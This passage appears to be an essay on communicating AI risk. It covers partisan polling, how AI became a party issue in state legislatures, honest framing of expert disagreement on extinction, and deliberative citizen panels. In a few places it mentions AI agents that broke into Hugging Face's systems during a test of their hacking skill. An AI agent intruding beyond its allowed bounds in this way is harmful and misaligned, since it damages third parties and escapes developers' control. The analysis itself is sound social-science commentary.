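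| August 2026 | Oppose building data centres in their community | 52% | 76% | Talking Points Memo |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 29% | 53% | YouGov |
| Autumn 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters | Los Angeles Times |

Each row of the table comes from a different question, so we can't conclude that the party gap grew from one point to 24 in fifteen months. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI without thinking the risks are very serious, and the parties may differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. YouGov might have found a wide gap in June 2025 too if it had asked its question then.

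Comparing two polls can mislead even when their questions look identical. In February 2026, Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64 per cent. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for 99 per cent of its respondents. Among people who gave a definite answer, 75 per cent told Pew that AI was moving too fast and 65 per cent told AP-NORC the same. A writer could use the first pair of figures to report that a summer of break-ins by AI agents had changed nobody's mind, or the second to report that worry had fallen by ten points, but neither conclusion has any real support.

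Pew asked people in 2024, and again in February 2026, how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share with little or no confidence fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. Democrats also became less confident than Republicans in the government to regulate AI. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

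The Axios Harris poll, which ranks companies by reputation, found a similar pattern. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026), which reported the poll in May, wrote that Democrats now had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with the poll's finding that 35 per cent of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

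The party gap therefore grew in views of AI companies. In confidence in the government, the parties switched places and the gap narrowed slightly, from 16 points to 13. The parties still overlap a great deal on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University found that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, while 39 per cent planned to vote Republican for the House of Representatives (Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)). If both figures cover the same voters, at least a quarter of those planning to vote Republican must have preferred such candidates, even if every other voter did too.

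Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the NBC poll, 20 per cent said Republicans were better at handling it, 19 per cent said Democrats, and the majority said neither or that both were about the same. AP-NORC found that only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better equipped. With so many people undecided, polls that compare the parties can easily contradict each other. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll with Republicans slightly ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

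### What the midterms added

Democrats won the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. The head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that day, and large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre in their own community (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

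The two results are consistent because a question about what decided someone's vote measures which issue mattered most to them. A voter can choose a candidate because of grocery prices and, on the same visit to the polls, vote against a nearby data centre. Similarly, few researchers name extinction as their main worry, but half of those surveyed put its probability at 10 per cent or more. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

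The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo think the backlash helped Democrats. Among opponents of data centres in their August survey, 48 per cent planned to vote for the local Democrat and 25 per cent for the Republican, and opponents were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view of data centres, and AI drove only 1 per cent of votes, so it is unlikely to have decided the result. The researchers also point out that Democrats now have a reason to make AI regulation part of their programme in Congress. This matters more for communicators, because the subject could become more partisan than these polls suggest.

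### How an issue acquires sides

A new subject has no party at first, and political scientists have watched AI lose that status in American state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022. They describe four triggers that can turn a shared concern into a party contest:

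- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators of both parties were willing to act against secretive software, but racial bias in software revived an old argument.
- **The policy tool.** A duty to inform people divides legislators less than a duty that the state enforces.
- **Who takes part.** When insurers line up against civil rights groups, legislators can tell which side is theirs.
- **The policy field the issue joins.** A question about AI in policing inherits the parties' quarrels over policing.

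Idaho's law on risk assessment software illustrates all four. In 2019 the state's Republican-dominated legislature considered a bill on programs that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such programs let racial bias into the courts. One representative denied that the bias existed. A spokesman for defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said that the real unfairness was in the existing bail system, which the software would help to replace.

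The bill's Republican sponsor then changed his argument, saying the trouble with the software was that nobody could tell how much weight it gave to each factor. The bill changed too. It had originally required proof that a program was free of bias, which some legislators thought impractical. An amendment dropped that requirement and kept a rule that the public could inspect the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets.

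The participants were also unusual. The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail, helped to draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so an established industry was asking Republicans for regulation. Finally, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislators who had opposed the bill took an interest, because the subject was now how Idaho used computers to make decisions about its citizens, whether or not they had been charged with a crime. The final bill passed unanimously.

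Jacobson and colleagues call this last move subsystem shopping, in which a policy's promoters look for the existing field where it will meet least resistance. A policy that meets more resistance can divide legislators by party, as happened in Colorado in 2021, when the legislature debated the use of AI in setting insurance prices. Supporters presented the problem as discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups backed the bill, ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for sweeping exemptions, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the same legislature restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools, with some Republican support. That debate covered several problems besides race, no large industry opposed the bill, and six academics spoke for it.

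The survey similarly found that 76 per cent of Democratic and 70 per cent of Republican legislators considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67 per cent of Democrats and only 38 per cent of Republicans favoured formal government regulation. The sample is very small, with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, because only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part. With groups of that size, a gap between the parties would have to reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a finding of "no significant difference" can't establish that the parties agreed. The 29-point gap over formal regulation exceeds that threshold.

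None of these laws was about extinction, so applying the four triggers to it takes some guesswork. Extinction through AI is a new problem on which neither party had a settled position, which ought to make it less divisive. The remedies are less promising, because a worldwide shutdown and compulsory licensing are among the most formal kinds of regulation. The choice of example also matters. Sixty-five per cent of the Democratic legislators and 29 per cent of the Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed their benefits, whereas the parties hardly differed over self-driving cars. A writer who illustrates loss of control with a military drone may therefore introduce an unnecessary partisan dispute.

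Voters may also bring their own views of who will gain from AI. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises the results. The survey covered what people thought AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, and the researchers sorted them into four groups by their overall pattern of answers. Some expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and others expected companies to replace workers and consumers to suffer. People who felt threatened favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt.

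These beliefs followed existing political loyalties, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. Dolan adds that voters tend to adopt the views of the leaders they support. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether people followed their leaders or chose both their party and their view of AI because of what they think about business and work.

### Did party leaders cause the gap?

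President Trump has given his supporters many party cues on AI. In July 2025 he signed three executive orders aimed at deregulating it, including one against "woke" AI, and accused the Biden administration of wanting to regulate AI to "censor it, control it, weaponize it" (The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*). That December he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that this order clarified where each political camp stood. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he opposed international restrictions that could slow American AI. Cues have come from the other side too, such as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with Democrats, to ban the development of superintelligent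 AI.

The best evidence that such cues had an effect comes from Pew's repeated question about companies. Between 2024 and February 2026, distrust fell by seven points among Republicans and rose by six among Democrats, larger changes than chance would usually produce in samples of about 5,000. A frightening incident or a wave of job losses would normally move both parties in the same direction, though perhaps not equally far. Opposite movements suggest that people were responding to something that meant different things to each party, and a president's praise for the industry fits that description. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened too late to have caused this gap.

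Anthropic offers a rough check on whether Republicans have warmed to AI in general. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In the Axios Harris poll, Anthropic's reputation differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta had become relatively more popular with Republicans. If Republicans had warmed to AI in general, Anthropic should have benefited too. But 2026 was its first year in the poll, so the size of the gap before the dispute is unknown.

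Trump's position cannot fully explain these changes in opinion. Democrats' concern about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Republicans' concern had fallen by June 2025, before Trump's orders that July. People also tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so Republicans would probably have come to trust federal regulation more after Trump's victory even if he had never mentioned AI.

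Fears about jobs explain less of the gap between the parties than one might expect. Forty per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans told Axios Harris that AI would harm their careers and wages. Age doesn't explain the gap, although Democrats are younger on average and young people are especially wary of AI. The age groups in that poll gave fairly similar answers about jobs, from 33 per cent among millennials to 42 per cent in Generation Z, and a party's average age changes too slowly to explain a gap that opened within two years.

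On data centres, voters' own interests seem to count for more than the president's view. Trump strongly supported building them and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without one, but 52 per cent of Republicans opposed them in their communities. When the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility bills. A different poll, in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that Americans had grown more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year. Party leaders evidently have less influence over what people think of a building they can hear from home. People have no such direct experience of extinction risk, so they may rely more on party cues when forming a view of it.

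Party leaders probably did widen the gap in trust in AI companies, though none of this evidence proves it. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of its participants where Trump stands on slowing AI. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises the nearest example, a randomised test for Politico. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in tax for a bill he endorsed, while his opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. If people respond the same way on AI, Trump's opposition to a slowdown may also lead more Democrats to support one, which would widen the gap from both sides.

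### Germany and Italy

An experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) suggests that political argument about AI does not have to divide people. The experiment, run in late 2024, randomly assigned people in representative samples from Germany, Italy and the United States to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, or to read nothing.

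The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the statements drew people towards the middle, because people responded more to a statement that contradicted their initial view of the technology. Support for the most one-sided petitions fell, and people who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign any petition. The results were similar in all three countries.

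The paper calls this "politicizing AI", but the invented politician had no party, so the experiment tested political arguments without party cues. The contrast with American opinion in 2026 suggests that the party label may be what divides people. The experiment also took place when, according to Battiston and colleagues, parties in Europe and the United States had barely taken up AI, and American parties have since done so. The paper is preliminary and hasn't been peer reviewed. It dealt with jobs and the economy, so its findings may not apply to the risk of extinction.

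Technology carries party cues in Germany too. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes online content regulation as less politicised there than in the United States, but notes that the Green Party has campaigned for strong rules against misinformation and hate speech. A German writer who discussed extinction and online hate speech in the same leaflet could unintentionally lead readers to associate it with a party.

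### What a communicator can do

The safest precaution is to present findings separately from policy proposals, so that a reader can accept one without the other. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found that officials of the two parties disagreed more about policies than about what AI would do, and the state legislators followed the same pattern. A writer might say: "In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skill. That shows developers can't yet be sure of keeping such agents within bounds." A separate paragraph would cover what Congress should do about it. No experiment has tested whether this separation keeps Republicans or Democrats reading, so the advice is an inference from surveys.

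It also conflicts with the research on fear, in which frightening messages worked better when they explained an effective remedy. A writer can satisfy both by offering remedies that appeal to different parties. Some people want the government to test AI models before release, while others would rather let courts make companies pay for the harm their systems do. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research institute with a stake in the argument, found that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead in AI, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others.

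Using speakers from both parties should help, because each party's supporters can then hear the warning from someone on their own side. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, provides some suggestive evidence from a survey that asked voters about quotations from several public figures. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 per cent agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against "the working man". Voters agreed least with Marc Andreessen, an investor who favours rapid development. But each speaker had a different quotation, and the Pope's was much milder than Hawley's, so the results may reflect the wording more than the speaker. A proper test would attribute the same quotation to different speakers.

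A Republican senator may not be able to offset the president's influence. In the tax experiment, Trump's endorsement had a larger effect than other Republican lawmakers' did, by some measures more than twice as large. The two speakers should also agree on the finding and say so openly. If a Republican and a Democrat use a joint appearance to argue about a bill, the audience would learn only which party is on which side. Academics can sometimes speak to both parties, as in Colorado, though their standing also differs between the parties.

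Choosing words that aren't associated with either party has become harder since Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that he regards AI's unpopularity as a branding problem. In October 2026 he called anyone who kept using the old term an enemy, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026). Elon Musk said he would rename his AI company to match, while OpenAI kept its name.

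The new term "super intelligence" is confusing as well as partisan. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that exceeds people in practically every intellectual task, and much of the argument about extinction concerns such systems. As Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out, a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" might now be about ChatGPT. A communicator would do better to keep using "AI", which nearly everyone understands, and to write "AI that is better than people at almost every mental task" when she means that. This description is longer, but it isn't associated with a party. When she quotes an official document, she should keep its wording and explain it.

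Readers associate some topics, like some words, with one party. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, while Democrats gave more weight to environmental harm. A warning about extinction that opens with data centres' water use will sound Democratic to many readers, and one that opens with beating China will sound Republican. Opening with jobs or human control is safer, because most people in both parties considered them important.

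Communicators could also warn people that someone is politicising the subject. In 2015 the political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman reported survey experiments on new energy technologies. Telling people that scientists agreed about a technology increased support for it, but that effect disappeared when people also read that politics had influenced the science. Warning people beforehand to disregard such claims largely restored the effect. Correcting the claims afterwards worked less reliably.

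Copying that warning directly would be a mistake. Bolsen and Druckman studied politicisation that stresses scientific uncertainty to cast doubt on a consensus. Researchers have no consensus on the probability of extinction through AI, so a warning to ignore talk of uncertainty would mislead people. A more modest version could read: "Politicians of both parties will use AI to attack each other. What a party says about it doesn't tell you how likely the danger is." Nobody knows whether this would work for AI, and it might draw more attention to the party fight.

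### When the conflict is real

A serious objection to all this advice is that people disagree about AI partly because they have different interests, so a communicator who smooths over the disagreement may be helping whoever benefits from silence. Idaho's legislature reached its unanimous vote by dropping the requirement that the software be free of bias, which had been one of the original reasons for the bill. The law let defendants find out how the program worked but did not require anyone to show that it was fair. Bail insurers, who had their own reasons for wanting to restrain the software, got a law they had helped to write.

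In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required companies to tell job applicants and get their consent if AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Some Democrats may have accepted the 2019 law as a step towards stricter rules, and some Republicans as a way to avoid them. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus". One Democratic representative argued that notification alone could give employers cover for using AI without addressing discrimination.

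The objection is right that writers should not hide conflicting interests. If a proposed pause in AI development would put chip workers out of work or cut the value of people's pensions, a campaigner for the pause should say so. If a company that warns of extinction would profit from rules its smaller rivals can't afford, readers need to know that too. But a writer can describe who gains and who loses without identifying either group with a political party. The fight over data centres, for example, sets residents who would pay higher bills against companies that want to build, and the residents include both Republicans and Democrats.

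When parties propose different things on AI, voters are entitled to a plain account of the differences. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties' silence about AI leaves a demand for action unmet, since 64 per cent of their control group wanted politicians to intervene. Elections can only settle a question that candidates disagree about in public. A journalist covering an election should therefore report that Trump opposes slowing AI because, he says, China would gain an advantage. She should report the case for slowing it in the same way, and keep both separate from what researchers have found about the risk.

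## Narrowing the gap between experts and the public

Communicators who find a gap between experts and the public usually try to change the public's mind. That makes sense only where the public is wrong. Experts make mistakes too, some earn their living from AI, and people who agree on the facts may still want different things.

### Who should move

Job losses worry the American public much more than they worry the AI experts Pew surveyed. The public may overestimate what AI can do, or experts may underestimate how quickly employers will adopt it. Experts may also worry less because their own jobs look safe, or because they would be less troubled by the same number of lost jobs. Communicators should find out which of these explanations is true before deciding whom to persuade.

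To test whether ignorance explains the gap, researchers can give accurate, balanced information to a random half of a lay sample and see whether that half moves towards the experts. Any shift may be small. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that in earlier experiments, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Articles did change readers' views of AI in the 2024 American experiment, but they were one-sided, so the change shows that readers were persuaded, not that they had been ignorant.

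Comparing old forecasts with what happened can show where experts were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent results on standard tests of AI suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The public has probably done worse, since it mostly expected even slower progress. Bringing the public into line with the experts would therefore improve its forecasts but leave them too low, so both groups should expect faster progress. This record doesn't show who is right about extinction, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether people can control it.

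The effect of self-interest is harder to isolate. Researchers can compare experts who earn money from AI with experts who don't. Pew, for example, found that university experts were much more distrustful of AI companies than experts who worked for companies. But people who trust those companies are also more likely to take a job in one, so the difference doesn't prove that earning money from AI changed anyone's views.

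A survey can test whether values are behind the gap by asking everyone to assume the same facts: "Suppose AI eliminates one job in ten over the next decade and makes the country a fifth richer. Would that be acceptable?" If experts and the public still answer differently, neither group has made a factual mistake, and more information about AI is unlikely to help. A communicator should then report the disagreement rather than try to correct it. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* makes a similar distinction, arguing that ordinary citizens are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, which doesn't ordinarily require diagnosing a technical incident.

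### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took audience questions for 13 minutes. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people working on AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might understand human goals better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin wrote up the audience's reactions in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

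About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies kept developing AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. Kestin and Soares used the midpoints of the ranges, so their headline result is a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a person who went from 59 to 61 per cent would count as having moved 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 went up and 6 went down.

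People's reactions depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

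The 20 per cent of experts who went down were two people, and Kestin and Soares describe the evidence for a downward trend among experts as weak. The experts also described themselves as such, and their expertise was in the arguments about existential risk, not necessarily in AI.

Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject did not significantly predict their estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less about it tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25, p = 0.01). The event therefore opened a gap between people who knew the subject and people who didn't.

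Those who had heard these arguments long ago arrived with estimates no higher than the newcomers'. They should have been higher if hearing the arguments gives people good reason to raise their estimates by 12 points, so the newcomers' increase is hard to explain as simply learning what the others already knew. Perhaps the others had also heard the counterarguments, in which case the newcomers' estimates may fall again once they hear those too. Or the newcomers may have been unusually worried to begin with, since they chose to spend an evening on a book with that title.

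Survey respondents reported their familiarity only after the event, so those whose estimates had just jumped might have concluded that they had known very little beforehand, and those whose views hadn't changed might have decided that they had known it all already. That alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

Confidence also rose, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people updated their beliefs and gained clarity. Persuasion would explain the rise equally well, since an hour with an able advocate would leave most people surer of the advocate's conclusion. Nobody asked the audience to explain the argument for existential risk or an objection to it, so the survey didn't measure understanding.

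The event also moved its audience's estimates further from those of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys, whose median was 10 per cent in December 2024. The two questions differ, because AI Impacts didn't tell researchers to assume unimpeded development, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 10 and 70 per cent. Soares would say that the audience moved towards the truth and that the researchers should do the same. Someone who thinks the researchers are about right has to conclude that the event made the audience's estimates less accurate.

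Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend, that they may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and that the study covered one event with one speaker. It also had no control group, so we can't tell how much people would have changed their answers just by thinking about the question twice. The second survey came straight after the event, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper. An outside team could easily run a better test by taking bookings for two evenings, randomly assigning people to one or the other, and surveying everybody between the two. It should also invite a second speaker who disagrees with the first.

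### Telling people what experts agree on

A consensus message takes much less time and effort to deliver than a lecture. The best-known example, from climate communication, is "97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming". The gateway belief model proposes that such a message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree, which is the "gateway" to their other beliefs. The higher estimate is supposed to make them more certain that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and more worried about it, which in turn increases their support for public action.

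*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) describes the largest American test, which used a sample of 6,301 people matched to the national population. The results supported the model. The consensus message changed what people thought scientists believed, and that change predicted changes in their own beliefs, worry and support for action. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, lists another American experiment in which consensus messages worked best in conservative parts of the country. Such messages would therefore appeal to anyone trying to avoid a partisan split.

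The main dispute is over the later steps in the chain. In 2017 Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about risk, argued that the message in the original 2015 experiment had not significantly changed the key beliefs or support for action. Van der Linden and his two colleagues replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs and, through them, increased support for action.

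An indirect effect is the product of two numbers. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of scientific agreement by 10 points, and people whose estimate is 10 points higher score 0.2 points higher on support for climate policy. The message's indirect effect in the model is then a gain of 0.2 points in support. But only the first number comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The second comes from comparing people who already differ, and those who favour climate policy may be more willing to believe that scientists agree. Randomisation shows that the message had an effect, but it can't show that the message worked by changing beliefs in the order the model describes.

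Cambridge SDMLab, a psychology group that works on the model, says researchers have also applied it to vaccines, genetically modified food and Brexit. It fits extinction through AI poorly, because the model applies only where experts have a consensus that the public can misjudge, and AI researchers don't agree on how likely extinction is. They are also guessing about an event with no precedent, so even if they all gave the same number, it would deserve less weight than climate scientists' agreement about the cause of warming that thermometers have already recorded.

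Claiming a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist could do lasting damage, because one interview with an eminent sceptic would expose the claim, and readers might then discount everything else the writer had told them. The effects of reporting the disagreement accurately are also uncertain. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports that in newer climate experiments, false claims about the scientific consensus changed beliefs and emotions less predictably than a consensus message did. Those claims denied a real consensus, so people may react differently to hearing that AI researchers really do disagree.

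Some things can honestly be reported as widely agreed:

- Hundreds of AI researchers and executives have signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They volunteered their names, so this doesn't show what share of researchers would sign.
- Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey were seriously concerned about AI making false information easier to spread.
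- OpenAI and METR agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

None of these is a consensus that extinction is likely. Most Americans also already accept the first. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed with the statement, though the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns on AI policy. Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. A consensus message might persuade some of the students, but it would have little room to change opinion among the public.

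An honest message to the public might read: "AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Hundreds of them, along with the heads of several leading AI companies, have said that reducing the risk should be a global priority." No experiment has tested whether this wording changes anyone's mind, but it is accurate, and a sceptical expert could not expose it as misleading.

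### Letting citizens question the experts

In deliberation, experts have to answer the questions that citizens choose to ask. The best-documented form is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing material that people with opposing views have checked for balance, and randomly assign them to small moderated groups. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the same survey again in private. A control group answers the survey both times without deliberating, so researchers can subtract any change caused by the news.

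In September 2019, Fishkin's group ran a large deliberative poll, America in One Room, at a hotel in Dallas. Over a weekend, 523 registered voters discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and their views were compared with those of a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties started at opposite extremes on 26 of these, and by the end the average Republican and the average Democrat had moved significantly closer together on 20 of them. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the control group hardly changed.

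Measures of party polarisation can mislead. Under the definition in Fishkin's 2021 article, two parties also count as less polarised if they end up on the same side of an issue. If Republicans moved from 3 to 6 while Democrats moved from 6 to 10, they would count as less polarised even though the distance between them had grown from three points to four. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, argue that it is more revealing to ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If everyone shifts in parallel, each person keeps the same allies and opponents.

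Several groups have now held deliberations on AI:

| Event | Who took part | Subject | What the organisers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | Members of the public from across England | AI in general, during the UK's AI Safety Summit | Recommendations, first of all a global governing body for AI |
| Meta Community Forum, October 2024 | About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey; about 1,000 controls | How AI agents should treat their users | More use of AI, better knowledge of some facts, a more positive view in several countries |
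| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 202 Americans and 52 Coloradans; 273 and 67 controls | Colorado's law on software that makes decisions about people | Opinions for comparison with the control groups |
| Citizens' Assembly, November 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general | 20 proposals and a more favourable view of AI |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | What AI agents may do for people | Caution about medical and financial tasks, less so with safeguards |

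The People's Panel spent a week hearing from experts, attending public events and following the summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports the panel's call for a global body, the recommendation in the table closest to the debate about catastrophe. The recommendations can't show how much the week changed anyone's opinion.

The Meta forum provides clearer evidence of learning. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that ran the forum, reports that participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still struggled with technical points, such as why chatbots make things up. The share of Turkish participants who used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. Support fell for the statement that AI will make people less lonely, so participants hadn't become keener on everything to do with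 AI.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American poll from October 2025 about predictive software in workplaces, health care and housing rather than chatbots. The Industry-Wide Forum a month later was about agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. Forum participants were open to agents handling riskier tasks if, for instance, the user had to approve the final step. They said this eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face and might well be more cautious now.

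None of these events was mainly about extinction or loss of control, and no citizens' panel on catastrophic AI risk seems to have been completed, though there are proposals for one. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the race to build powerful AI to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each player gives up if they expect the others to. They argue that companies and governments would slow down if they could verify that their rivals were slowing down too and had a witness they all trusted. They propose a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity and independent of both companies and governments. It is unclear whether the US and Chinese governments would trust such an assembly.

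### What can go wrong with a panel

The Swiss assembly shows how much depends on the organisers. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the people who replied, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 said they were free for all four days. A weighted draw then picked 40 who resembled the population in age, sex, education and politics. The draw corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. For example, 49 per cent of them had a university-level degree, compared with 37.5 per cent of the final group. But the draw couldn't correct for traits nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in AI, and only about six in every thousand people invited took part.

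According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 63 per cent of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were concerned about jobs. But the 20 proposals cover topics such as retraining, copyright, labels for human work and cybercrime. None is specifically about losing control of AI, though the preamble asks for limits on what AI systems may decide on their own. The first day's expert presentation covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs and Swiss projects. If the experts had also debated loss of control, the proposals might have been different.

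The organisers also had something at stake, since one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right about how its staff behaved, but they could hardly have noticed any argument that nobody presented to them.

The choice of briefing material is therefore the most serious objection to deliberation on AI. The Swiss participants left with a more favourable view of AI, while the Harvard audience left more afraid of extinction. Both changes could be reasonable, since someone can come to like AI more and also fear its most advanced forms more. But whoever chooses the speakers seems to have a good deal of influence over what people conclude. For a panel on extinction, the organisers could let MIRI write one case and Narayanan and Kapoor the other, then let each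 side correct how the other describes its position.

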